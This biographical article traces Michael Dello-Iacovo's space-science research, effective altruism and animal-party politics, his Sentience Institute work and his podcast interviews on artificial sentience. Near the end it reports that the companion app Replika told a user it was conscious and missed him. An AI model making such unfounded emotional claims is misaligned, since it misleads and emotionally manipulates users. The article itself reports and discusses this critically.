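# Michael Dello-Iacovo: from space science and animal politics to Sentience Institute

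## Geophysics, effective altruism and animal politics in Australia, to 2022

Michael Dello-Iacovo is an Australian researcher who trained as a geophysicist and earned a doctorate in space science at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He ran the charity Effective Altruism Australia, stood for the New South Wales parliament for the Animal Justice Party, and in 2022 joined Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to extend moral concern to animals and machines.

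Most of his work outside geophysics relies on a few terms. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A dog that burns its paw is in pain, while a thermostat responds to heat but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. The moral circle is the boundary around the beings whose interests are given moral consideration. Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* (2023) traces the idea to the historian W. E. H. Lecky in 1869 and credits the Australian philosopher Peter Singer with popularising it in 1981. The institute draws it as a set of rings, with full consideration at the centre, discounted consideration further out and none beyond the edge. In real societies the pattern is less regular. Americans, for example, revere the bald eagle as a national symbol but give most other birds little or no moral consideration.

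Moral circle expansion is the effort to extend moral consideration to more kinds of beings. Farmed animals are the obvious candidates, and sentient machines or programs (artificial sentience) are more speculative ones. The institute wants each being's interests to get full weight. It does not want identical treatment for all, because interests differ and a pig, for example, has no interest in voting.

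Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where time and money do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Effective Altruism*, describes it as a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so members can disagree about questions such as whether chickens matter morally. Longtermism, a view common within the movement, holds that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

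Dello-Iacovo has himself argued for the first step towards longtermism, that harm to people who don't yet exist matters. Posting as michaeldello on the discussion site LessWrong, he asked readers to imagine a time bomb planted in a childcare centre for six-year-olds and set to go off in ten years. Planting it is wrong even though none of the victims exists yet. The example works well against anyone who thinks a harm doesn't count because its victim is unborn. It doesn't settle how much the far future should weigh against the present, which is the main dispute about longtermism. He added that on the "block" view of time, in which past, present and future are all equally real, a future person exists in the same way as someone in the next room. This argument supports his case only for readers who already accept the physics and metaphysics behind that view.

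### Listening to loose ground

Before his doctorate, Dello-Iacovo worked as a geophysicist for Santos, an Australian oil and gas company, according to the author's note to his 2016 article *Effective Altruism Is Changing How We Think About Charity*. He lists a BSc and a PhD in "astrogeophysics" on his profile at Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects. His thesis applied seismic methods to space exploration, with the aim of helping to mine beyond Earth and deflect asteroids. He was a doctoral candidate by September 2016 and still one at the March 2019 state election. UNSW was a natural place for the work. *The future of space mining*, from AusIMM, the Australasian mining profession's institute, lists seismic studies among the topics taken up by UNSW doctoral students in off-Earth mining.

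In a seismic survey, a source such as a hammer blow, an explosive charge or a vibrating crystal sends a pulse into the ground. Receivers at known distances record when the pulse arrives and how strong it still is. Distance divided by travel time gives the wave's speed, which depends on the material. For a compression wave (P-wave), in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel, the speed is √((K + 4G/3)/ρ), where K is the material's resistance to squeezing, G its resistance to shearing and ρ its density. For a shear wave (S-wave), it is √(G/ρ). Part of the pulse bounces back from each boundary between layers, and the timing of the echo gives the boundary's depth.

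Oil companies find reservoirs by measuring how vibrations travel through the ground, and the same approach might find water on the Moon. Satellites observe only the top layer of lunar soil. The University of Maryland's *Scientists Use Moonquakes to Locate Lunar Ice* explains that ice stiffens the surrounding soil and changes how fast vibrations cross it. Researchers were still developing that method in July 2026, well after Dello-Iacovo's experiments.

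The problem is regolith, the layer of dust and broken rock that covers the Moon and many asteroids. Solid rock carries a wave through a continuous body, but in loose grains the wave has to cross from one grain to the next through tiny contact patches, whose stiffness depends on how hard the grains are pressed together. For idealised round grains, the force on a contact grows as the 3/2 power of how far the grains squash into each other, so the stiffness of the contact grows as the cube root of the force. Wave speed is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so it rises as P^(1/6), where P is the pressure.

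On Earth the weight of the soil above supplies that pressure. Lunar gravity is about a sixth of Earth's, so by the one-sixth rule a wave at the same depth in the same soil would travel roughly a quarter slower. On an asteroid with a hundred-thousandth of Earth's gravity, it would travel at about a seventh of the speed. Sánchez, Scheeres and Quillen (2022), in *Transmission of a Seismic Wave generated by impacts on Granular Asteroids*, found the same dependence when they simulated waves in beds of soft spheres, provided that P includes the pressure the wave itself creates. The wave from a hard enough impact therefore stiffens the ground as it travels, and the simulated waves could still reach hundreds of metres per second at the very low pressures inside an asteroid. They also lost energy extremely fast, whatever the pressure or the speed of impact. This may be the bigger problem for a surveyor,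 who can't detect an echo that dies out on the way back.

Dello-Iacovo took measurements with Serkan Saydam, a mining engineer at UNSW, and Robert Anderson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Dello-Iacovo, Anderson and Saydam (2017), in *The effects of the space environment on seismic data collection*, described tests with a single pair of piezoelectric devices, crystals that turn voltage into vibration and back, one to send a pulse and the other to receive it. The samples ran from ordinary sands, clays and soils to simulants, which are powders made on Earth to resemble the soil of Mars, the Moon or an asteroid. The team used a vacuum chamber to remove the air and, for low gravity, flew the experiment on a jet in parabolic arcs, which give short spells of near-weightlessness.

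From these runs they worked out how wave speed related to air pressure and to gravity for each material. The aim was to save money by letting engineers test a seismic instrument in an ordinary laboratory and convert the readings into what it would record in space. The team left out temperature, static electricity in the dust and the natural background shaking of another world, and named all three as work for others. Temperature is a serious omission for the Moon, where the surface temperature varies by hundreds of degrees between day and night.

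Some of the numbers appear in a paper by Dello-Iacovo, Saydam and Anderson on fine sediments. P-waves travelled through a lunar simulant at 98.6 metres per second at a source frequency of 54 kilohertz. In a Martian dust simulant, the speeds were 83.1, 61.3 and 72.6 metres per second at 24, 54 and 150 kilohertz. All of these are well below the speed of sound in air, while P-waves travel through solid rock at several kilometres per second. The Martian speeds fall and then rise as the frequency increases, so a measurement at a single frequency would be an unreliable guide to the material.

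The researchers wrote that lower air pressure "appeared" to slow the waves and weaken them further, and they considered several possible explanations. The one-sixth rule does not obviously explain the effect, because air sits between the grains as well as above them, and removing it from both places need not change how hard the grains press on each other.

At 54 kilohertz and 98.6 metres per second, a wave is under two millimetres long, which suits a small sample in a chamber. A survey reaching metres or more into the ground needs far lower frequencies, because loose soil absorbs short waves first. The experiments help show how instruments and soils behave in space conditions, but more work would be needed to image an asteroid's interior.

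Such a picture would matter for mining because a company would want to know what an asteroid holds before paying to reach it. UNSW (2022) described the appeal of asteroids as their concentration of metal, citing an analysis that indicated more nickel in one asteroid two kilometres wide than in the whole Earth. That can't be literally true, because Earth's core holds vastly more nickel than any asteroid, but it is more believable as a comparison with known ore deposits. A miner would also need to dig, and Dello-Iacovo and four others co-wrote a 2022 paper, in UNSW's *Select Publications*, on whether very small tunnels in lunar regolith would stay open. They used the Discrete Element Method, in which a computer tracks each grain.

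The simplest way to deflect an asteroid is to crash a spacecraft into it years ahead of time, changing its speed very slightly. The effect depends on the asteroid's interior, because a loose pile of rubble absorbs the impact differently from a solid block and throws off debris whose recoil adds to the push.

He came to doubt that better asteroid deflection is clearly good. He writes as MichaelDello on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where one of his posts is titled *Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad*. On LessWrong, he explained that his main worry was that a botched mission could steer a harmless asteroid into Earth, or that someone with bad intentions could do it deliberately. Since the natural risk is so low, he judged a man-made impact much more likely than a natural one over the next hundred years. He put no number on the man-made risk,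 which is a serious gap in the argument. Aiming an asteroid at a planet takes long and precise work, which other countries might well notice and try to undo. Still, his reasoning has an uncomfortable consequence for his own field, because knowing how a rubble-pile asteroid responds to a push would help people steer one toward Earth as well as away from it.

### A year at Effective Altruism Australia

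Dello-Iacovo grew up Catholic and went to a very religious school. In an interview with Sentientism, a podcast and website promoting "evidence, reason & compassion for all sentient beings", he said he realised at 19 that none of what he had learned at school was true, and then struggled with the fear of death because he no longer believed in heaven. He looked for meaning elsewhere and settled on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He and the host also discussed a TED talk by Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty did much to inspire effective altruism. It is unclear from the published interview notes whether the talk drew him to effective altruism.

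He says he became involved in the movement in 2015. He co-founded The Life You Can Save Adelaide, a local group named after Singer's book on giving to the very poor, and worked as a research analyst for Charity Science, a nonprofit. By September 2016 he was acting chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia. His own profile dates the role from 2016 to 2017, while the biography on a Meetup page for one of his talks lists only 2016.

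In that period the organisation worked mainly on overseas poverty. It used research from charity evaluators, above all the American group GiveWell, to direct Australian donors to the charities that did the most with their money. Independent Australia, a news site, described it in 2019 as making grants to international development charities and teaching Australians to think about impact. Devpolicy's *Peter Singer's effective altruism* (2016) reported that most such groups worldwide also concentrated on global poverty and gave less attention to animals and global risks.

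In a 2016 article for Pro Bono Australia, a news site for charities, he made the case for effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. He opened with a programme in Western Australia that gave electronic baby dolls to almost 3,000 schoolgirls to discourage teenage pregnancy. A study in *The Lancet* found that pregnancies went up. He argued that good intentions need testing and that a lot of money was at stake, since Australians had given over A$6.8 billion to charity in 2014. He used as a benchmark GiveWell's estimate that giving about $4,600 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, would save a life.

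He also defended "earning to give", the practice of taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He presented it as one path among several and noted that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, recommended it to fewer than one person in five. He himself, however, had left industry for a full-time doctorate. Neither his short biographies nor the notes to the Sentientism interview include his reason.

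A reader of the article objected that GiveWell had misjudged a charity she volunteered for, later named as Room to Read, a literacy organisation. Dello-Iacovo answered that GiveWell cannot analyse every charity, that its review might be out of date, and that evaluators disagree about what to measure. The last answer is the strongest, but it also limits what GiveWell's rankings can show, because evidence can rank charities only after someone has chosen what to measure. GiveWell measures something like wellbeing or healthy years of life, and a literacy charity can look mediocre by that measure while doing very well at getting children to read.

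In 2016 he publicly pledged to give away everything he earned above A$45,000 a year. When he ran for parliament, he said in VegNews' *Vegan Politician Will Donate Half of His Salary to Animal Charities* that he would give over A$50,000 a year if elected. At his figure of $4,600 per life saved, that sum would have saved about eight to eleven people a year if it had all gone to bed nets, depending on whether he meant US or Australian dollars. But it would not all have gone to bed nets. According to the headline, it would go to animal charities, though in the quotation he spoke only of charities "working to help those most in need".

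### The Animal Justice Party

As a child he cared for companion animals and ate other animals. He told Sentientism that he first became vegetarian for environmental reasons, which made him more open to the ethical case for veganism, and that he then became vegan.

But he never treated diet as the main thing. On the Effective Altruism Forum he argued that vegans who dine at fancy restaurants could do much more good by eating modestly and donating the difference to an effective group such as The Humane League. The ideal, he added, was to do both. He also considered whether meat-eaters might offset their meals with donations, as air travellers offset carbon, but he was wary of the idea because he suspected people would use it as an excuse to eat meat and then not donate. He knew it was hard to persuade people of this utilitarian view of veganism, since most vegans he met outside effective altruism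 thought in terms of duties and prohibitions.

Writing as MichaelDello, he explained why he entered politics, one of the few steps for which he left a written reason. He said he became active in the Animal Justice Party because he thought the movement had overlooked advocacy from inside political parties. Early advice from 80,000 Hours and others had looked mostly at the United States and Britain, where small parties struggle to have any influence. A dedicated member of a small party can also become senior quickly and then have, in his words, "a modest influence on party policy and strategy".

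He followed that course himself. Manifund lists him as a board member of the party from 2018 to 2022. At various times he also sat on its New South Wales state committee, national policy committee and youth wing committee, and was deputy convener of the state branch. He stood for election several times.

The best documented of these campaigns was for Heffron, a lower-house seat in Sydney, at the New South Wales election of 23 March 2019. He said he wanted parliament to represent "those who don't get a vote", by which he meant animals, the environment and future generations. In effect, he was campaigning for moral circle expansion. Five days before the vote, he discussed the party and his work for it on *Protecting Animals 31* (2019), an episode of Knowing Animals, a podcast on animals and ethics hosted by the philosopher Josh Milburn. Ron Hoenig, the sitting Labor member, kept the seat.

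The party was almost certain to lose Heffron from the start, and the electoral system explains why it ran anyway. Each lower-house district elects one member, so a party with a few per cent of the vote gets nothing. In the upper house, voters across the whole state fill 21 seats at a time in proportion to the vote, and a full quota is one twenty-second of the total, about 4.5 per cent. According to Wikipedia's *Animal Justice Party*, the party won only 1.95 per cent statewide in 2019, which is less than half a quota. But the last seats go to the candidates who are furthest ahead once the full quotas run out, and Emma Hurst took one of them, joining Mark Pearson, who had won a seat for the party in 2015.

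Votes can also help a small party that doesn't win a seat. Australian voters rank the candidates, and parties hand out cards recommending an order. In a close district, a major party will make promises in return for a better place on a small party's card. Dello-Iacovo made a related argument to a candidate from France's animalist party, who feared that French rules made winning nearly impossible. He conceded that rival parties respond mainly to the fear of losing a seat, but said every vote also shows them that some people care enough about animals to vote on the issue.

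The South Australian election of 2022 gives his theory some support. Other members of the party ran that campaign, though he reviewed a draft of an account of it. The party spent about A$100,000 and won 1.5 per cent of the upper-house vote and no seat. In a pre-election deal, Labor, which went on to form the government, promised changes to the state's Animal Welfare Act and A$500,000 for plant-based protein. The bargaining therefore seems to have worked, though a promise is easier to get than a law. The extra spending brought no visible gain in votes, since the party had won 2.17 per cent in the same state four years earlier after spending A$18,000.

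### "Future proof"

Alongside his party work, he hosted *Morality is Hard*, a podcast on the theme that everyday moral choices are harder than people think. He also kept a blog and ran a YouTube channel called Vegan Space Scientist.

In the Sentientism interview, Dello-Iacovo held that suffering and wellbeing are the only things a sentient mind can ultimately value, and that anything else people think they value is either a means to these or a self-deception. Many philosophers would dispute that. People say they want to know the truth even when it hurts, or to keep a promise to someone who has died, and showing that they are deceiving themselves takes more than assertion. The view does give him a clear test for who counts morally, which he stated on Sentientism's *Michael Dello-Iacovo*: "Suffering matters, no matter who experiences it."

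Dello-Iacovo called sentientism "future proof" in a conversation that also covered insects, aliens and digital minds (Sentience Institute's term for AI systems that have, or seem to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, agency or sentience). The published notes do not include his explanation, but he most likely meant that a rule based on the capacity to suffer, unlike one based on species, does not need rewriting whenever a new kind of creature turns up. The main difficulty is then one of evidence rather than ethics, because someone still has to find out whether a bee or a program feels anything. On panpsychism, the theory that consciousness is present in all matter, he allowed that electrons might be "conscious" in some very boring sense but said they still would not be sentient.

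He also told Sentientism that spreading good values and widening the moral circle was a good bet, given how uncertain both morality and the world are. He had at some point asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for feedback on a career combining animal advocacy with longtermism, and in 2022 he took a job at Sentience Institute.

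## Strategy and research at Sentience Institute, 2022 to 2024, and after

Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis founded Sentience Institute in 2017 as a small nonprofit think tank in the United States. Both had come from Sentience Politics, an animal advocacy group. According to the institute's staff biographies, Kelly Anthis was executive director for the first three years and wrote many of the early grant applications. Jacy Anthis wrote *The End of Animal Farming* and later worked at the institute while doing a doctorate at the University of Chicago. The institute studies how societies have widened the moral circle and what shapes people's attitudes today. It does not campaign itself, but hopes that activists, donors and governments will use its findings.

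Sentience Institute first focused on farmed animals. Ladak (2021), in *2021 End of Year Summary*, explained that moral circle expansion was too broad to study as a whole, and that farmed animals were an important and neglected part of it where progress seemed possible. The founders had considered starting with digital sentience, but doubted that a new nonprofit on the subject would get much traction. In late 2020 the institute added artificial sentience as a second focus, because other groups had by then taken up farmed animal research and hardly anyone was building a field around sentient machines. The longtermist reason was that copying a program takes few resources, so the sentient beings of the far future might be mostly artificial, and many of them might be too unlike us to attract sympathy. By June 2023 most of the institute's work concerned digital minds.

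To explain why someone worried about powerful AI might work on moral attitudes, Sentience Institute referred readers to an argument Jacy Anthis made in 2018. Many longtermists prioritise AI alignment, the work of getting a very capable AI to do what its designers intend, because they fear a misaligned one could wipe out humanity. Anthis answered that saving civilisation is worth only as much as the future it leads to, and he put the expected value of that future close to zero. He argued that powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and that their successors might use vast numbers of sentient programs for labour, experiments or amusement. He guessed, admittedly on intuition, that there was a 5 to 30 per cent chance the moral circle would fail to reach all sentient beings. He thought almost nobody was working on that problem, whereas self-interest would draw people to alignment anyway.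 He conceded that alignment research had a better track record and was probably a little easier to make progress on.

Gregory Lewis, who had given the institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the argument, made the strongest objection in the comments. He wrote that wider sympathies among AI's designers might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. A designer who cares nothing for animals could still build a system that learns better values than his own, and one who cares about every sentient being could still be selfish, get caught in an arms race or make a technical mistake. Much depends on whether an AI that took its values from people would correct their blind spots. Anthis thought the AI's initial values would heavily influence its final ones. Lewis also found farmed animal campaigns an odd way to influence the people who build AI, an objection that the institute's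 later turn to digital minds partly addresses.

### Strategy Lead and Researcher

Until 2022 the institute had hired only researchers. Anthis (2020), in *2020 End of Year Summary*, reported that it had no administrative staff. Early in 2022 it advertised for someone to do non-research work. Sentience Institute's *Generalist* listed grant applications, copyediting, recruitment, the newsletter and podcast interviews among the possible tasks, offered $45,000 to $60,000 a year, and left the job title open. There were 108 applicants for that post and another 98 for research posts, from whom the institute hired two. The institute's summary of the year does not specify which of these posts, if any, went to Dello-Iacovo, though much of his later work was among the tasks listed for the generalist.

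He had started by August, when Sentience Institute released the 18th episode of its podcast. In it, he introduced himself as strategy lead and researcher and took over as host (Sentience Institute, 2022).

As part of his job, he and Anthis edited a colleague's review of research on propaganda and mass media. The colleague re-examined 82 studies of organised attempts to change attitudes or behaviour and upheld the earlier conclusion that such campaigns work, but warned that the effects are small and that journals may have left out many of the failures. Sentience Institute (2023) thought the review might help advocates for farmed animals and for AI safety.

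Another part of his work was asking for money. Anthis signed the institute's annual summaries for 2020 and 2024, Ali Ladak the one for 2021 and Janet Pauketat the one for 2025. The summaries for 2022 and 2023 were posted on the Effective Altruism Forum from Dello-Iacovo's account, and both gave a "michael" address at the institute for questions, feedback and offers of collaboration. The 2023 summary also gave the address for anyone considering a major contribution. So he was a contact for donors and probably drafted at least some of the text, although both summaries use "we" throughout and mostly describe other people's research.

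He also helped with recruitment. In a listing posted from his account, Sentience Institute (2023) sought a researcher on digital minds, preferably from sociology, economics or human-computer interaction, because its existing staff were mainly psychologists. The listing mentioned staff in the United States, Britain, Greece and Australia. The generalist advert a year earlier had mentioned only the first two, and the addition of Australia is consistent with his being based in Sydney.

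His main piece of writing for the institute was a December 2022 essay on how animal farming might end. He also commented on AI risk under his own name, posting on the Forum as MichaelDello. He agreed that the language models of the time did not seem to threaten a global catastrophe, but worried about connecting them to virtual assistants that could send emails and make bookings. He wondered whether a spectacular failure on a small scale, with some lost productivity and a few security breaches, might scare people into taking safety seriously. He called this "a complete spitball". Its obvious weakness is that nobody can be sure of keeping such a failure small, and a company might fix the particular fault and carry on as before.

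### Raising money after FTX

The institute's budget was small and varied from year to year. Its annual summaries came out before the year ended, so their spending figures cover only part of each year. The *2019 End of Year Summary* (Sentience Institute, 2019) gives $182,261, and the figure for 2021 was $109,825. In 2022, Dello-Iacovo's first year, the institute reported spending $154,362 and kept its fundraising goal at $90,000 (Sentience Institute, 2022). In 2023 spending rose to $227,762 and the goal to $150,000.

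Administration grew fastest, from about $8,000 (5 per cent of spending) in 2022 to about $50,000 (22 per cent) in 2023, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. Some of that may reflect a change in how costs were categorised, since the 2022 summary listed insurance, software and an office subscription under administration, while the category was mostly staff time according to the 2023 summary. A full year of a strategy lead's salary could also have contributed, but neither summary breaks down salaries, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from his.

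The 2022 appeal came out in the same month that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and one of the two largest funders in effective altruism, collapsed. EA Forum's *Sentience Institute* listed no grants from FTX as of July 2022, only $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute still expected much less money, because far more groups were now asking other funders for help. A year later it was also competing with many new AI organisations. After both its 2022 and 2023 hiring rounds, it said it had turned away good candidates it could have hired with more funding.

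FTX's collapse also seems to have hurt an attempt to bring the field together. On 7 July 2022 the institute hosted the first call between organisations working on digital minds. It expected to hold two a year, with participants including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The second took place on 5 January 2023. By the end of that year the institute was reconsidering the calls because interest had declined "since the fall of FTX". That phrase suggests, but doesn't establish, that the collapse caused the decline, though groups worried about their own survival would have had less time for a field that barely existed yet. In April 2023 the institute had tried a research workshop instead, where Yochanan Bigman presented his work on attitudes towards AI.

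### What Americans think about sentient AI

The institute's best-known project in these years was the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Dello-Iacovo's colleagues did the research, and his visible role was sharing the results with supporters. In each wave of the survey, a sample of American adults meant to match the national population answers the same questions. The first wave, in 2021, came before ChatGPT and provided a baseline from before most people had talked to a capable chatbot.

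In 2021, 74.91 per cent of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48.25 per cent that they deserve a place in the moral circle. The decimals suggest more precision than a poll can give. With 1,000 respondents, for example, the sampling error for a figure near 50 per cent is about three points either way, so a result of 48 per cent could not show which side had the majority. Before seeing the results, the institute's researchers and users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, predicted them. They underestimated the moral concern that respondents expressed on 18 questions and overestimated it on 6.

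Moral concern for AI was significantly higher in 2023. That year 68 per cent agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to large language models if they develop the capacity to suffer, and 39 per cent supported a "bill of rights" for sentient robots and AIs. Twenty per cent believed that some AIs were already sentient, and 10 per cent believed that ChatGPT was, with another 37 per cent unsure in each case. Forty-nine per cent said AI development was moving too fast, 2 per cent said too slowly, and 71 per cent supported regulation to slow it down. The launch of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise in concern, but comparing two survey waves can't separate its effect from that of other events in between.

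A more basic reason for caution is that most of the moral questions are conditional, so someone can agree that sentient AIs deserve respect while being certain that none will ever exist. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing. Sentience Institute distinguishes the moral circle people report from the one their behaviour shows, and its surveys on farming suggest how much the two can differ. In 2021, 49.1 per cent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although almost everyone in the country eats meat. AIMS shows that many people are open to moral concern for machines, but not how they would act if that concern required them to spend money or give up convenience.

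His colleagues also studied who cares about AIs and which AIs they care about. In a separate study of 300 Americans, being a science fiction fan and substratism (prejudice against a mind because of the material it is made of) were among the strongest predictors of moral attitudes to AI. *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment that varied 11 features of imaginary AIs. A physical body and helpful behaviour towards others raised people's concern for the AIs most. Neither is good evidence of sentience, so a program that could suffer but had no body might get less sympathy than a friendly robot that felt nothing. In two further experiments, people read about an AI or human assistant that had done something wrong. In both, they judged AIs in general more harshly after one AI's misconduct, but the same effect for humans appeared in only one experiment.

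The institute ran new waves of AIMS in late 2024 and in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gave no percentages from them but reported several papers based on the survey. One found that people's trust in government, AI companies and AI systems, along with their perceived risk from AI, predicts their support for regulation, from slowing development to banning data centres or work on sentient AI. Another project compared how people see the minds and moral standing of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. Earlier studies had mostly asked about "AI" as a single thing, which makes less sense now that the word covers so many different systems.

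### After the institute

Dello-Iacovo left in 2024 after two years. His Manifund profile gives the dates but no reason. That December Anthis wrote the annual summary himself and kept it short, explaining that research had left "limited time for fundraising". Dello-Iacovo had handled the previous two appeals, so his departure may have contributed to the shortage of time, although Anthis didn't make that connection.

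On the profile, which is undated but must have been written in or after 2024, Dello-Iacovo said he was looking for work in research, communications or strategy, ideally connected to effective altruism or longtermism. In the meantime he was working on a YouTube channel about science and ethics, which he hoped might provide part of his income. His situation may have changed by late 2026.

In about 2024, he also gave $600 through Manifund to AI, Animals and Digital Minds 2025, an event on the subjects he had worked on at the institute. He explained that the overlap between AI and animals seemed "highly neglected" and that he trusted the organiser to make the project work.

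## The podcast interviews on artificial sentience

Jamie Harris hosted the Sentience Institute Podcast until 2021. After a year's gap, Dello-Iacovo took over with episode 18 in August 2022. He hosted six episodes, the last in February 2024, and Sentience Institute had released no newer ones by 2026.

The guests changed when Dello-Iacovo became host. Most of the 17 earlier interviews that Sentience Institute lists are about helping animals. For example, Leah Garcés of Mercy For Animals talked about investigating factory farms, and Elliot Swartz of the Good Food Institute talked about what was delaying cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Dello-Iacovo interviewed only academics, four of them philosophers and two psychologists, and only Matti Wilks talked mainly about animals. Harris's guests could usually assume that a pig suffers and discuss what to do about it, but Dello-Iacovo's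 guests had to ask whether a machine could suffer at all, which nobody could reliably test.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), the German philosopher argued for a pause in attempts to create artificial sentience. He had co-founded the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness and served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. His hunch was that conscious machines were not close, but he didn't trust hunches, including his own. He knew of at least four research groups that had more or less said they would build a conscious machine if they could. He also pointed out that the scientists behind nuclear fission hadn't expected to achieve it so soon.

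Metzinger argued that because there is no accepted theory of which systems are conscious, nobody can rule out that a machine will become conscious soon, perhaps without anyone noticing. A program that suffers could also be copied a vast number of times. He thinks such an explosion of suffering has already happened once, in biological evolution, which produced animals that cling to life even when it is not in their interest. Engineers who model machines on the brain might reproduce that trait. He said we should not take the risk, because so much is at stake and the odds are unknown.

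When Dello-Iacovo asked whether the proposed moratorium meant stopping machine learning, Metzinger said it was much weaker than that. Funders would not support projects that aim to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risk creating it, and would put more money into consciousness research and a theory of suffering that applies to minds made of any material. The pause would last up to 30 years. It could end sooner if researchers found a feature that every conscious system must have, because engineers could then safely build machines without that feature.

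The biggest gap in the proposed moratorium is commercial AI. A company that builds a capable system to make money may not be trying to make it conscious, and whether it "knowingly" risks doing so depends on a theory of consciousness that nobody has. Metzinger accepted that no rule could forbid accidents, and he didn't expect governments to adopt the moratorium. He mainly wanted to start a discussion. Even the research he favours is risky, because someone might test a theory of suffering by building a robot that suffers. Dello-Iacovo asked whether talking about a moratorium could excite people and speed up development, and Metzinger thought that "could really happen".

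Shortly before the interview, a Google engineer had claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Dello-Iacovo asked whether such claims, or failed predictions of sentient AI, could leave people less willing to believe a real case later. Metzinger agreed that the public might tire of the subject if nothing happened for ten years. He didn't think their disbelief would be rational, though, because a field can progress slowly for decades and then advance suddenly when someone combines ideas from several disciplines. He also cited the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s for thinking about robots' civil rights early, before the public became too agitated for a calm discussion. Metzinger added that perhaps experts should have that discussion somewhat apart from the public.

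This explains why people should keep listening after a false alarm, but Dello-Iacovo had also asked how to persuade them to. Keeping the debate among experts might prevent some false alarms but would do little to build the public support that a moratorium needs. Metzinger also worried about the opposite mistake. He expected fluent chatbots to produce a "social hallucination", in which much of the public, perhaps starting with young children, believes that the machines are conscious and ignores experts who disagree.

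### Robots, children and language models

Kurt Gray, a social psychologist at the University of North Carolina, had also started out in geophysics, and told Dello-Iacovo that he left because he cared more about people than rocks. In Sentience Institute's *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), Dello-Iacovo asked him how people would perceive minds in AI and robots. Gray said people generally credit robots with thinking and planning but not with feeling, and that a robot that does seem to feel unnerves them. He also used this to explain why people don't want AI making moral decisions in medicine, where they want a doctor who cares about them. Dello-Iacovo then asked whether a machine would have to actually feel, or whether a convincing show of emotion would be enough. Gray thought it would be in 99 per cent of cases.

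In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), Dello-Iacovo asked Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, for the best arguments for giving robots rights. Gunkel first cited the possibility of sentience, then robot ethicist Kate Darling's argument that abusing robots may corrupt the abuser. His own argument is based on how a thing relates to us, so a robot can have rights without feeling anything, as a river or a corporation can. He said that 12 American states had already given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. Dello-Iacovo objected that children treat stuffed toys as sentient, and players may do the same with video game characters, without obvious harm. Gunkel replied that such reactions are neither good nor bad in themselves, but society has to manage them. His approach is useful for deciding right of way, but it doesn't establish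 whether anyone can wrong a robot.

Wilks, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, discussed speciesism, or prejudice based on species, in Sentience Institute's *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023). Asked how much of speciesism people learn from others, she described studies in which adults would save one person over a hundred dogs or pigs, while children aged about five to ten would save two dogs or six pigs over one person. Many other biases appear by about age four, so she suspected that this one was largely learned. Dello-Iacovo wondered why, if so, children didn't pick it up from their parents much earlier. Wilks conceded that social learning was probably only part of the explanation, and suggested that young children follow a simple rule to help everyone until they discover that helping can require sacrifice. She and three colleagues developed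 the subject in a 2025 paper, "When development constricts our moral circle", which she discussed on Knowing Animals' *Children's moral circles with Matti Wilks* (2025).

Dello-Iacovo asked Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, about the dangers of claiming too much or too little for AI. In Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023), Millière placed the models of the time somewhere between "fancy autocomplete" and human-like intelligence. A system trained only to predict the next word can learn grammar and much about the world, because both improve its predictions. Exaggerating its abilities encourages people to trust false answers or fall in love with companion apps, while dismissing those abilities leaves the public unprepared for manipulation and misinformation. Dello-Iacovo also asked what it meant that GPT-4 had outscored 90 per cent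 of people on a bar exam. Millière was impressed but warned about contamination, where test material is already in the training data. He is now at Oxford and still studies whether AI systems understand and reason or only mimic language, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Raphaël Millière*.

### Schwitzgebel's two design rules

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, proposed that companies avoid building machines whose moral status is unclear. In Sentience Institute's *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI* (2024), he explained two rules he had worked out with the philosopher Mara Garza.

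Under the "design policy of the excluded middle", designers should not create a system that a substantial share of serious experts think may deserve something like human rights while others think it is a mere machine. Once such a system exists, there is no safe way to treat it. If its owners use it as property, they might be keeping a slave, but giving it rights just in case would also have a downside. Schwitzgebel imagined a fire with two such AIs in one room and a person in another. A rescuer who counts each AI as a person's equal should save the AIs, but if they feel nothing, the rescuer has let a person die to save two computers.

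Engineers could avoid the problem by leaving out features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as loops that feed information back through the system, whenever a program works without them. But Schwitzgebel expected some useful machines to need those features. An insect finds its way around by tracking its own limbs and ranking its goals, and a robot that does similar work may need a similar design. If that robot also had a language model, it would be, in effect, a talking lobster, and some reasonable experts would consider it conscious. Following the rule could therefore mean not building machines that companies badly want.

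Under the "emotional alignment design policy", a machine should provoke feelings that fit what it is, so that users aren't confused. A sentient machine might have eyes and whine when someone mistreats it, while an unfeeling one shouldn't lead anyone to think it has feelings. Schwitzgebel approved of ChatGPT's more or less flat denial that it was sentient. He was less happy with Replika, a companion app that had told him that it was conscious and that it missed him when he was away.

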